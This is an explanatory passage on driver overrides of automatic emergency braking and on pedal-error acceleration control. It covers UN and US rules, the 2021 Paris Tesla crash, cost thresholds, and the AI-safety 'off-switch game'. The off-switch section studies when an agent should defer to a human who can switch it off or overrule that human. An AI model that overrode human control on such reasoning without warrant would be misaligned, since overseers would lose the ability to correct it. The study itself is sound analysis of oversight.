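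An accurate driver model may become inaccurate once the agent begins to help, because people change how they drive. In Zhou and colleagues' simulator experiment, drivers generally took longer to brake when they shared control. Even a short delay can cause a collision. Suppose an agent has trained with drivers who react in 1.0 second and has learned to let them brake for an obstacle 25 m ahead. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in that time and brakes fully stops 1.3 m short of the obstacle. If drivers come to rely on the agent and react in 1.3 seconds instead, they hit the obstacle at 27 km/h, unless the agent detects within a tenth of a second that they have not braked when expected.

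## The driver's power to cancel automatic braking

To override automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver has to do something the car can measure, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor. The car then releases the brakes. Its sensors measure only what the driver's hands and feet do, and a driver might press the accelerator in the same way after checking that the road is clear, when startled by the sudden braking, or when trying to press the brake. The override's designer has to decide how the car should distinguish between these cases.

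The rules and crash records on this question concern production AEB, and none of the systems involved is known to use reinforcement learning. The rules and records still matter for learned agents because an agent that brakes in emergencies would have to meet the same rules, and engineers can write the override by hand even if the braking policy is learned.

### Acts that can cancel the braking

The UN rule for AEB in cars and vans, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), lets the driver interrupt the braking by "any positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency, such as kick-down (pushing the accelerator all the way down) or operating the indicator. The introduction adds steering and refers to a "conscious action". An override therefore needs a deliberate act by a driver who is aware of the emergency, which excludes resting a foot on the pedal, reacting by reflex or pressing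 the wrong pedal by mistake.

Under the override clause, each carmaker lists the driver actions that cancel automatic braking and gives the list to the testing body that assesses the car for approval. The clause does not set a pedal position, a steering angle or a minimum duration. The thresholds for a Tesla Model 3 that crashed in Paris in 2021 appear in *Rapport d'enquête technique sur l'accident d'un véhicule électrique* (2024), by BEA-TT, the French bureau that investigates land transport accidents.

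| Act | Threshold in the Model 3 | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the accelerator | Past 90 percent of its travel, or more than 50 percent beyond its position when the braking began | A startled reaction, or aiming for the brake |
| Steering | Faster than 200° per second, or more than 50° from the angle when the braking began | A startled swerve, or a sharp turn already under way |
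| Releasing the brake pedal | At least 0.5 seconds after the braking began | Easing off because the car is already braking hard, or a foot that slips |
| Operating the indicator | Not on Tesla's list | A turn the driver planned before the danger arose |

With a 90 percent threshold for the accelerator, a foot resting on the pedal cannot cancel automatic braking. In the recorded driving before the Paris crash, the driver had not pressed the pedal past 40 percent. But a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake can still cancel the braking, because drivers who press the wrong pedal tend to press it hard. BEA-TT cites an NHTSA review of just over 200 crashes that Tesla drivers had blamed on sudden acceleration. In 97 percent of them, the driver had pressed the accelerator to at least 85 percent.

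Steering is better evidence of awareness, since a driver who steers around something has usually seen it, but the swerve may come too late. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 9 m from an obstacle and has to move 2 m sideways to clear it. If the tyres allow 7 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the car moves only about 1.5 m sideways before it reaches the obstacle. If the swerve has cancelled the braking, the car hits the obstacle at close to 50 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² in a straight line would have reduced the impact speed to 25 km/h.

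Few people would operate the indicator by reflex, but drivers mostly use it for manoeuvres they planned earlier. A driver may signal a turn and then fail to notice that the car in front has stopped, so the signal does not show awareness of the emergency. The indicator would be better evidence of awareness if the system counted it only when the driver operated it after the braking began.

A driver may release the brake after looking again and finding no danger. But a driver who feels the car braking harder than expected may also ease off because the agent seems to have the situation under control, which means leaving the braking to the agent rather than overriding it. A driver who was not already pressing the brake cannot give a signal by releasing it.

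Sensors can register the agent's own braking as the driver pressing the pedal. In the Paris crash, the brake pedal moved down 16 mm and a switch registered a press, although BEA-TT thinks the driver's foot was very likely on the accelerator throughout. The automatic braking had probably moved the pedal. If software treated the pedal's return as the driver releasing it, the agent could cancel its own braking. Designers therefore need a sensor that distinguishes the driver's force on the pedal from the system's.

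### The Paris crash

On the evening of 11 December 2021, an off-duty taxi driver was taking his family to a restaurant along the avenue d'Ivry. He was driving manually at just under 20 km/h, in a lane 4 m wide beside a concrete barrier. He had just passed some pedestrians and was pressing the accelerator gently when the car braked by itself. BEA-TT found no obstacle that could explain the braking and considers it a probable false activation.

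The brake pressure rose from zero to 49 bar in 0.16 seconds. The automatic braking stopped after 0.29 seconds. The accelerator was at 29 percent about half a second before the braking began and at 96 percent about half a second after. The car slowed to 8.5 km/h, then accelerated for about 20 seconds with the pedal mostly at 100 percent. The driver steered into a cycle path, where the car hit and killed a cyclist at 118 km/h. It then hit street furniture at 140 km/h, injuring about twenty people.

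BEA-TT believes that the driver mistook the automatic braking for regenerative braking, which slows this car whenever the driver eases off the accelerator. If so, he pressed harder to keep the car moving. The warning came at the same moment as the braking, and only a passenger heard it. His press then cancelled both the braking and the warning that could have explained it. The investigators concluded that the main cause was that he did not realise he was pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. They list the power to cancel AEB with the accelerator as a contributing factor. They also considered an electrical fault, but the recorded pedal data indicated that the driver had pressed the accelerator.

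The timing suggests that the accelerator press was not an informed override. BEA-TT estimates that a driver needs about one second to detect something, identify it, decide and act, so a press that cancels the braking after 0.29 seconds must have begun too early to be a considered response to it. The press met Tesla's threshold but not the regulation's condition of awareness. The Model 3 already ignores a brake release in the first half second, and a similar delay for the accelerator would have stopped this press from cancelling the braking for at least that long. The delay would also prolong a false activation for a driver who reacted quickly, and half a second of braking at 8 m/s² takes 14 km/h off the car's speed.

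Releasing the brakes did little harm by itself, because the car would have rolled on at about 8 km/h. The cyclist's death and the injuries came from the acceleration that followed. A car could separate the two by letting the press cancel the braking but limiting the motor until the driver lifts off and presses again. (Regulation 175 deals with pedal error more generally.)

BEA-TT argues that if the driver had not been able to cancel the braking, the car would have stopped and the driver would have remained aware of what it was doing. Braking at 8 m/s², it would have stopped within another 0.3 seconds. However, the driver would probably still have been pressing the accelerator when AEB released the brakes, so the car might have surged forward again. Whether the stop would have prevented the crash depends on how the software would have responded to an accelerator that was already pressed.

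### The UN rule and the French dispute

Deactivation has stricter conditions than an override, set out in UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), a Spanish text of the regulation as amended up to September 2023. A carmaker may provide an off switch, but it must require at least two deliberate acts and must not work above 10 km/h. AEB must come back on the next time the driver starts the car, and a warning light must stay on until then. These conditions would not suit an override, which has to work at speed and within a fraction of a second. They are reasonable for deactivation because it removes protection for a whole journey rather than for one intervention.

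The override clause is the same as in 2020, but a related clause on unwanted braking has changed. Carmakers originally had to avoid automatic braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision, and now have to avoid it where there is no risk of an imminent collision. A UN working party put UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 6 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) forward for a vote in June 2026. The proposal covers cars with automated driving systems and deactivation through the stability control, among other things, but lists no changes to the override clause.

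After the Paris crash, BEA-TT recommended that Tesla stop letting drivers cancel automatic emergency braking with the accelerator. The investigators reasoned that the accelerator is a poor way to cancel it because the system brakes only when it expects to hit something within moments. They preferred that drivers cancel it with an action meant to avoid a collision, such as steering or braking. Their recommendation to the French government went further than this reasoning, since it would remove the driver's power to interrupt emergency braking altogether.

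Tesla (2025) replied that a driver who could not cancel a false activation would be unable to protect the car from traffic behind. The company argued that a rear-end collision above 70 km/h could injure or kill people in either car. It also said that Regulation 152 does not permit a system that prevents the driver from cancelling braking with the accelerator.

Tesla's safety argument is stronger than its legal one. The regulation requires some means of interrupting the braking and mentions kick-down (pressing the accelerator to the floor) only as an example. The Model 3 also lets the driver cancel braking by steering or releasing the brake pedal, so it seems Tesla could stop using the accelerator for this and still comply. But at motorway speed, turning the wheel by 50° could make the car skid, and a driver can release the brake only after pressing it. The accelerator may then be the only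 practical way to cancel a false activation.

The French government also rejected removing the driver's power to cancel automatic braking. DGEC (2025), the responsible ministry directorate, replied that AEB must not prevent drivers from controlling the car through conscious actions. It proposed defining awareness more precisely and requiring that the driver be aware of both the automatic braking and any emergency. In its view, the abrupt press in Paris should not have interrupted the braking.

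This would fix a flaw in the present wording. In a false activation, a driver who correctly sees an empty road has no emergency to be aware of. Awareness of the braking is a more useful test, but the car still has to infer it. Requiring a minimum delay after the warning, or requiring the driver to release the accelerator and press it again, would give stronger evidence of awareness than pedal position alone.

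France took the issue to the UN in September 2025 with *Improving AEBS Reliability*, which drew on the Paris crash and media reports of false activations. The French representative said the country's market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. The complaints therefore go well beyond one crash, but their rate cannot be calculated without the number of cars or the distance driven.

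The representative of OICA, the international association of carmakers, replied that pressing the accelerator was one way to suppress unwanted braking. This does not address the difficulty in the Paris crash, where the accelerator suppressed the braking without the driver knowing. He also doubted that AEB rules were the main cause of a crash at 140 km/h in a city, which is consistent with the investigators' conclusion that the main cause was the pedal mistake.

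A new UN group began work in April 2026 and is due to deliver revised text for Regulation 152 by September 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026), the group's tasks include braking for pedestrians at night, avoiding collisions at higher speeds, and investigating whether false activations can be avoided. The published summary of its tasks does not mention the driver's power to interrupt braking. Avoiding collisions at higher speeds may also make false activations harder to prevent, because it generally means braking earlier, when the agent has less evidence that a collision is coming.

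### Overriding supervised driving systems

Under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-supervised automated driving, the driver remains responsible for the driving and must be able to override the system at any time. Overriding such a system is more routine than overriding AEB. Drivers often prefer a different gap or speed from the one the software sets, and overriding it seldom means giving up the last chance to avoid a crash.

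The pedals also work differently under adaptive cruise control and AEB. The Paris car's adaptive cruise control, which was not active at the time, switches off when the driver presses the brake. If the driver presses the accelerator, the car goes faster than the set speed, and the cruise control resumes when the driver lifts off. Under AEB, pressing the brake should not switch off the agent's braking, because the driver may be braking too weakly and need the agent's help.

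The difference causes a problem when a supervised driving system also acts in emergencies, as Tesla's has done since September 2026. If the system is braking hard for a real obstacle and the driver presses the brake lightly, a supervised driving system would normally disengage, which would weaken the braking just as the driver asked for more. To avoid this, the software has to keep the larger braking demand until the emergency is over, whichever system requested it.

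Under Regulation 152, a carmaker may suspend automatic emergency braking (AEB) or change its settings without informing the driver while an automated driving function controls the car's speed, provided the car can still avoid collisions at least as well as AEB does in manual driving. This preserves protection, but the driver may not know which system is braking or which action will cancel the braking.

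### The American standard

The American rule takes nearly the opposite approach. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* bans most off switches and has no clause on whether a driver can override an intervention.

| | UN Regulation 152 | American Standard 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling one intervention | The car must provide a means | No provision |
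| Off switch for the driver | Allowed, with at least two deliberate acts and not above 10 km/h | Banned, except in police vehicles |
| Automatic deactivation | Allowed in situations the carmaker lists | Allowed in low-range four-wheel drive, in tow mode, or when another active system would interfere |
| After a restart | AEB comes back on | AEB comes back on, except in some low-range off-road settings |
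| Braking without danger | The carmaker must design the system to avoid it | Less than 0.25 g beyond manual braking in two track tests |

Carmakers asked for permission to fit a manual off switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB), but NHTSA (2024) refused, saying the rule already addressed their concerns. The refusal protects drivers who would switch AEB off after one annoying intervention and forget to turn it back on. It also makes the rule's lack of an override clause more important, because a driver whose car keeps braking for no reason has no off switch and can cancel the braking only if the carmaker chose to allow it.

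In the track tests, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second after the collision warning, unless cruise control is active. No test checks what happens if the driver keeps pressing the accelerator or pushes it to the floor, so a car could pass whether or not this cancels automatic braking.

The tests are much clearer about the brake pedal. In some, the test driver brakes one second after the warning, just hard enough that the car would slow at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²) without help from AEB. The car must still avoid the vehicle ahead, at speeds of up to 100 km/h.

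Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h warns its driver 3 seconds before it would hit a stationary car. When the driver starts to brake, the stationary car is 56 m away, but the driver's braking alone would need 98 m to stop the car. Stopping in time takes a deceleration of at least 6.9 m/s², so AEB has to supply the extra 3 m/s². If the car treated the driver's press on the brake pedal as an override and left the braking to the driver, it would hit the stationary car at 66 km/h. The agent must therefore be able to add to the driver's braking, whatever the carmaker decides about cancelling.

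The false-activation tests limit automatic braking on a clear road. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, which a radar can mistake for an obstacle. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's braking. If the driver is not braking, the car may still lose about 9 km/h in a second. If the driver is braking at 0.4 g, total deceleration must stay below 0.65 g.

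A driver would notice braking just below the limit, but it is much less dangerous than a full intervention at 8 m/s². However, the limit applies only in these two tests, which leave out many of the conditions on the Paris street. UN approval also included a test between parked cars 4.5 m apart, but BEA-TT points out that the lane where the Model 3 braked was only 4 m wide. The street was also dark, with reflections and a barrier that can distort radar signals.

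On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to comply from September 2029 to September 2031, in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal and is open for comment. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking, which could provide better evidence of how often drivers need to cancel automatic braking.

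### The argument for a final human say

People who want drivers to have final authority over braking argue that the driver sees more than the agent, bears the responsibility, and needs a way to correct the agent when it is wrong. Each of these claims supports a somewhat different power to cancel.

In slides on emergency braking, Seiniger (2021) argues that the driver should always be able to override automatic emergency braking (AEB), because the driver sees more and the system may wrongly predict a crash. AEB detects targets quite well, but it typically has incomplete information about the scene and cannot reliably infer what the driver intends. Seiniger adds that AEB can safely intervene once the driver can no longer avoid the obstacle by steering.

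Whether an agent can wait until the driver can no longer steer clear, and still stop in time, depends on the car's speed. Moving 2 m sideways at 7 m/s² takes 0.76 seconds, so at a speed of v m/s the last chance to steer comes 0.76v metres from the obstacle. The last chance to stop under full braking comes at v²/19.6 metres. These distances are equal at 53 km/h. Below that speed, an agent with instant brakes can wait and still stop in time. Above it, the agent must either brake while the driver might still steer clear or wait until it is too late to stop. The driver's better view of the scene is therefore a stronger reason for an override on fast roads than in towns, as long as the obstacle is real.

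The objection is that AEB tends to act when the driver is not using that better view. A driver looking at a phone sees less than the agent does. Even a driver who is watching the road may press the accelerator for the wrong reason, and such presses make up a larger share of overrides as the agent improves. Li Auto reported more than 100 correct activations of its learned system for every false one. Suppose that drivers press the accelerator in 30 percent of false activations and only 1 percent of correct ones. At a ratio of 100 to 1, 100 false activations lead to 30 overrides and 10,000 correct ones lead to 100, so only 23 percent of overrides cancel a false activation. Some of the others may be harmless because the driver can see a way past the obstacle, but a press is weak evidence that the road is clear.

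According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Finnish Crash Data Institute examined 75 fatal crashes from 2018 to 2023 involving cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB). AEB started to brake in only 2 of them, and active driver input prevented it from activating in 8. These figures can't establish whether drivers are usually wrong to override AEB, because justified overrides and successful AEB interventions seldom end in fatal crashes and are therefore largely missing from the data.

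Another reason to let drivers override automatic braking is that the person responsible for the driving should have authority over it. The Model 3's European certificate classes the car as not automated, so its driver is responsible for the driving at all times. DGEC's insistence that AEB must not block the driver's conscious control fits this view.

One reply is that the law could make the carmaker responsible for the seconds in which AEB acts, so the driver's responsibility would no longer be a reason for the power to cancel. Another is that responsibility requires knowledge as well as power. BEA-TT observes that drivers cannot know how well their AEB performs, because manuals list its limits only in general terms. The Paris driver had the power to cancel and used it unknowingly. Responsibility therefore supports a power to cancel knowingly, which is narrower than a rule under which every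 hard press cancels the braking.

The most practical reason to let the driver cancel automatic braking is to remedy false activations, which can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car at 70 km/h brakes needlessly at 8 m/s², with another car following one second (19 m) behind. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If no one cancels the false activation, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of 43 km/h. If the driver in front cancels it after one second and holds the remaining speed, the second car stays at least 7 m away. If cancelling takes 1.5 seconds, the smallest gap is 1.4 m.

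BEA-TT objects that false activation is a reliability problem, and that drivers cannot counter it because they do not expect it. Stopping times support the second claim at low speed. Braking at 8 m/s² slows a car by 29 km/h in one second, so if a false activation begins below 29 km/h, the car stops before a driver who needs a second to react can cancel it. An override that takes effect sooner is probably a reflex or a movement the driver had already begun, as in Paris. At 110 km/h, the car is still travelling at 81 km/h after that second, so cancelling can prevent most of the loss of speed. Better reliability would reduce the need for a remedy at any speed, but a large fleet would still have some false activations at Li Auto's ratio.

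Tesla and the investigators are partly arguing about different speeds. Tesla's example is a rear-end collision above 70 km/h, while the Paris car was travelling at less than 20 km/h. A rule could let a hard press of the accelerator cancel the braking at once on a fast road, but require stronger evidence of intent in slow traffic, such as lifting off the accelerator and pressing it again. That would take about a second and be hard to do by reflex. Drivers would still need some way to cancel the braking at low speed, because a driver trapped between the barriers of a level crossing may have to drive through one, and AEB could treat it as an obstacle.

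## When the agent may overrule the driver

A driver who floors the accelerator while the agent brakes for an obstacle may be overriding the agent on purpose or pressing the wrong pedal. The first driver may be trying to break through the barrier at a level crossing, while the second may be in a car park and want the car to stop.

UN Regulation 152 largely prevents an agent from overruling the driver during automatic emergency braking (AEB), because the driver must have some way to interrupt the braking. But a newer UN rule, Regulation 175, requires a car to ignore part of a full press of the accelerator when something is right in front of it.

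### Regulation 175

Japan proposed the rule in 2022. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022) summarises the first discussion. Germany's expert pointed out that such systems could overrule the driver. The carmakers' association OICA replied that regulators had so far not accepted this for systems as simple as AEB. France asked about false positives.

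The regulation came into force on 23 June 2025. The UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175* lists 59 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. Each party decides whether to make the system compulsory.

The test begins with the car 1.0 m or 1.5 m from an obstacle. The test driver pushes the accelerator all the way down, and the car has to limit the resulting acceleration. The table follows *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要*, a summary by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) that also covers the amendment UN members adopted in 2025.

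| | Original rule | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Automatic passenger cars for fewer than ten people | Automatic goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes |
| Obstacles | Vehicles and walls | Pedestrians |
| Starting condition | Standstill | Creeping |
| To pass | No collision, or an impact at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 percent slower than the car would be going with no obstacle there | From a creep: no collision, or the car stops accelerating by the moment of impact |

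The 30 percent condition is stricter for ordinary cars, and the 8 km/h limit is stricter for powerful ones. A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² would reach a wall 1.5 m away at 10.8 km/h, so it may hit the wall at no more than 7.6 km/h. An electric car that accelerates at 6 m/s² would reach it at 15.3 km/h and may hit it at no more than 8 km/h. Speed over a fixed distance grows with the square root of acceleration, so the ordinary car must halve its average acceleration and the electric car must cut it by almost three quarters.

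Creeping is the slow forward movement of an automatic car when the driver releases the brake. Drivers often approach parking spaces this way, so by leaving out creeping, the original rule missed an obvious setting for pedal errors. The requirement for creeping cars is looser, however. As worded in MLIT (2025), it requires the car to stop accelerating at or before impact but does not limit its speed. A car creeping at 6 km/h that then accelerated at 3 m/s² over the 1.5 m to the wall would hit it at 12.4 km/h, yet would seem to meet the requirement if it cut the power at the moment of contact.

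A car can pass the test from a standstill by limiting motor power, without using its brakes. The driver can still brake, steer, and move forward at a limited speed. The regulation also allows the system to be off if the car displays this to the driver, and it sets conditions for the system to come back on. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later supplement requires the car to tell the driver if the system is not ready six seconds after the powertrain starts.

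At the level crossing, this overrules the driver less than full emergency braking would, because the car could still reach the barrier, though slowly. The test ends at the impact, so it does not show whether the car would then have enough power to push the barrier aside.

### The crashes behind the rule, and the ones it misses

The case for the regulation rests partly on Japanese and British accident data. Older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than others to press the accelerator by mistake, according to a UN press release that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished. People over 75 made up 4 percent of Japanese licence holders in 2009, and the release projected 9.2 percent for 2025. In the UK, seven out of eight pedal errors that also involved confusion over gears happened in automatics. That figure would be more informative if we knew what share of cars on the road were automatics,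 but it helps explain why the regulation covers only automatics.

These data show who makes pedal errors more clearly than they show how many crashes the regulation would prevent. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Canada examined 14 real collisions caused by pedal error and found that only a few would have triggered a system built to Regulation 175's criteria. The Paris crash would not have triggered one, because the Tesla was already moving at nearly 20 km/h with no obstacle in front of it.

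Pedal errors in moving cars occur at speeds from low to high and seem to account for a large part of the cost to society, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置［走行中］シナリオの試験・評価方法の策定について*. Japan's car assessment programme plans to start rating cars on such cases in 2027 at the earliest.

Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the US are now sponsoring a global version of Regulation 175 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ACPE*, 2024). The US and Canada do not apply Regulation 175, so a global rule could bring the same requirements to North America. The drafting group first met in November 2025 and planned research for 2026 that could widen the conditions under which a car must intervene. The group may also propose changes to Regulation 175 to keep the two texts consistent.

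The group still lacks much of the evidence it needs. South Korea's vehicle testing institute is analysing recorder data from nine real crashes in which the manufacturers found no defect. It is also collecting data on how elderly drivers normally use the pedals, but that study will not produce results in 2026. Without data on normal pedal use, designers cannot tell how often a given trigger would overrule a driver who meant to accelerate.

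Carmakers already sell pedal-error systems, using sensors ranging from ultrasonic sonar to stereo cameras, and some also brake at low speed. But as of May 2026, no vehicle had been certified under Regulation 175, according to a suppliers' list published by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan will require new domestic models to meet the original version of the regulation from September 2028 and the amended version from September 2030. The Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029* reports that South Korea proposed in October 2025 to make pedal-error systems compulsory in passenger cars from January 2029.

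### A threshold for overruling

Whether the agent should overrule the driver depends on how likely the car is to crash if the agent gives way, and on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the car will crash if the agent gives way, given that the agent is braking and the driver is pressing the accelerator. Let C_f be the harm done by braking needlessly, and C_m the harm that braking would have prevented when the agent wrongly gives way.

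If the agent prevails, it causes needless braking with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_f. If the driver prevails, the expected cost is p · C_m. The agent should therefore prevail when

(1 − p) · C_f < p · C_m

which rearranges to

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Suppose needless braking does 5 units of harm and a missed danger does 100. The numbers in this calculation are invented unless the text gives a source. Braking is then justified when the probability of danger exceeds 5/105, or 4.8 percent. The agent should prevail even if it is wrong in 19 out of 20 disagreements, because a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as needless braking.

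Suppose that once per million kilometres, a driver presses the accelerator while the agent is braking for a real danger. The outcome depends on how often drivers press it during false activations over the same distance.

| False activations with the accelerator pressed | p | Cost if the agent prevails | Cost if the driver prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 100 | 100 |
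| 50 | 2.0% | 250 | 100 |

The agent should overrule the driver if there are ten false activations but defer to the driver if there are fifty, even though it could be equally good at recognising real obstacles in both cases.

Whether the agent may overrule the driver should depend on who is more often right when they disagree, not on who makes fewer mistakes overall. In a hypothetical million kilometres of driving, someone has to judge whether to brake 10,000 times. The agent misjudges 50 of these occasions, all by braking for nothing. The driver misjudges 100: 99 by looking away or braking late, and one by pressing the accelerator in front of a real obstacle. If the driver also presses the accelerator during each false activation, the driver accelerates while the agent brakes 51 times, and is right in 50 of them. The agent's better overall record comes from situations in which the driver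 was not pressing the accelerator, so there was nobody to overrule.

To estimate p, a carmaker also has to decide which disagreements involve a real danger, because a count of correct and false activations doesn't show how many drivers would have crashed. In the previous section's example, based on Li Auto's ratio of correct to false activations, drivers press the accelerator 100 times with a real obstacle ahead for every 30 times without one. If all 100 presses would end in a crash, p is 77 percent and the agent should prevail easily. If 99 of those drivers had seen a way past the obstacle, only one press in 130 would end in a crash, so p would be 0.8 percent and the driver should prevail.

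The number of real cases will also be small. If a test fleet recorded 3 real cases and 90 false ones over 3 million kilometres, p would appear to be 3.2 percent. But a count of 3 is compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so p could be between 0.7 and 8.9 percent, a range that includes the threshold. With 100 times as much driving and the same proportions, the range would narrow to between 2.9 and 3.6 percent. Only a large fleet could show which side of the threshold p is on, and the answer could change with each software update.

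### Why the answer changes with speed and with the pedal

Regulation 175 covers acceleration from a standstill, where the case for overruling the driver is strongest. If the driver meant to accelerate, holding the car back delays them by a few seconds. If that delay counts as a loss of 0.1 units and hitting a person or a shopfront as a loss of 20, the threshold for overruling is 0.5 percent. Hardly anyone has a good reason to floor the accelerator a metre from a wall, so p, the probability that the driver is making a mistake, should be well above that.

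On a motorway with a car close behind, needless braking might do 40 units of harm. With the harm from a missed danger still at 100, the threshold rises to 29 percent. This supports Tesla's argument that the driver needs to be able to cancel a false activation at high speed. It does not support letting every press cancel the braking, because an agent with few enough false activations would still exceed the higher threshold.

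The agent also has to intervene more strongly when the car is moving at speed. Limiting the motor is enough to keep a stationary car from driving into a wall, but a car at 50 km/h with its power cut would still cover 15 m in little more than a second. The agent therefore has to brake, and braking by mistake is dangerous to the traffic behind.

The way the driver presses the pedal can raise or lower p. In the example with fifty false activations, the odds are 1 to 50 that the danger is real. Suppose a very fast, full press of the pedal is ten times as likely in a pedal error as in a deliberate override. If the driver presses this way, the odds become 10 to 50, so p is about 17 percent and the agent should prevail. If the driver then lifts off and presses again, and that is ten times as likely in an override, the odds return to 1 to 50 and the driver should prevail.

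Authority could therefore change within a second or two as evidence arrives. The risk is that some people who have hit the wrong pedal will also lift off and try again, believing that the brakes have failed. Crash-recorder data could show how often they do this.

### The off-switch game

A well-known argument from research on AI safety favours letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues set it out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which describes a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot is considering an action but is uncertain how much the human would value it. Call that value U. The robot has three choices:

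- act at once and bypass the human, which is worth the average of U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off.

If the human knows U and never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. The human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This average cannot be lower than zero or the average of U, because it replaces every loss with zero. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative, because the human has information the robot lacks.

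Braking fits the game if U is the value of continuing to brake compared with having the driver cancel it. With the values used above, U is +100 if the danger is real and −5 if there is no danger. If the agent thinks the two are equally likely when it starts to brake, braking regardless of the driver has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 5, or 47.5. Deferring to a perfect driver has an expected value of 50, because the driver cancels only the false activations.

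Real drivers sometimes cancel when they should not or fail to cancel when they should. If a driver makes each mistake with probability e, deferring is worth 50 · (1 − e) − 2.5 · e.

| Chance that the driver decides wrongly | Value of deferring | Value of braking regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| 2% | 49.0 | 47.5 |
| 5% | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| 10% | 44.8 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 39.5 | 47.5 |

The advantage of deferring disappears at an error rate of 4.8 percent, which is also the threshold for p. Both calculations compare the real dangers that the driver would wrongly cancel with the false activations that the driver would rightly cancel. The off-switch game explains why a driver with good information should prevail, and the threshold shows how good that information must be, but the game is not an independent reason to let the driver prevail.

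A more accurate agent gains less from deferring to the driver, because it leaves fewer false activations to correct, while the driver could still make a serious mistake whenever the danger is real. At Li Auto's ratio of 100 correct activations to one false one, if drivers cancel 30 percent of the false ones, deferring helps only if they wrongly cancel fewer than about 1 in 6,700 of the correct ones.

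The type of human error also matters. The original paper models an imperfect person with a "soft-max" rule, under which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Pedal error does not follow that pattern, because a driver whose foot is on the wrong pedal presses harder as the danger grows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the soft-max assumption as typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have. Its result, that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, fits braking better because it allows for a person who makes the worst mistakes when the most is at stake.

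A driver can also reason perfectly and still be wrong because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an agent who each have only part of the information. For example, the car's radar may pick up a vehicle braking behind a van that blocks the driver's view, while the driver may recognise that the object ahead is a drifting plastic bag. Neither should always defer to the other. An agent that knew which objects the driver could see would be better able to decide whether to overrule them than one that knew only how accurate drivers are on average.

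The game also assumes that switching off is safe, with a value of exactly 0. But cancelling the braking at 50 km/h leaves the car moving towards whatever is ahead. Switching off comes closest to being safe when the car is already stationary, which is also when the agent has least need to let the driver take over with the accelerator.

### What the agent fails to see

The case for overruling the driver assumes that the agent has detected a hazard, but tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, show that production AEB often fails to detect one. In AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022), the systems did well against stationary vehicles, performed less well at higher speeds and failed to prevent collisions with vehicles crossing their path at intersections. The intersection tests included a side-on collision and a left turn in front of an oncoming car.

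Newer cars do better, but only in some of these situations. *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (Automotive Fleet, 13 November 2026) reports AAA's tests of four 2026 models that have AEB designed for intersections. All four avoided a crash in the standardised left-turn tests, but three failed to avoid another vehicle that turned into their path. Four models are too few to estimate a failure rate for new cars in general, but the contrast suggests that good results in a standard test, and any estimate of p based on them, may not carry over to a similar situation outside it.

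Pedestrian braking systems also perform poorly in the dark. They failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40 percent of the time after dark, at around 25 mph (40 km/h) and in otherwise ideal conditions, according to Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking still flawed at night* (2025). More than 80 percent of American pedestrian deaths from 2018 to 2022 happened on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, where a car has less time to detect someone and stop.

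In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the American AEB rule. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that a road safety group objected that the same department is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

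These failures do not directly weaken the case for overruling the accelerator, because an agent that misses a pedestrian does not brake. But they do rule out letting the agent cancel the driver's braking just because it has detected nothing. Suppose that a driver who brakes hard at night is right nine times out of ten, so the odds of a real danger are 9 to 1. If the agent misses 40 percent of pedestrians and never brakes on an empty road, its failure to react multiplies those odds by 0.4, to 3.6 to 1. The danger is then still real in 78 percent of the cases where the agent does not react. Even if the driver were right only half the time, it would be real in 29 percent of them, far above 4.8 percent.

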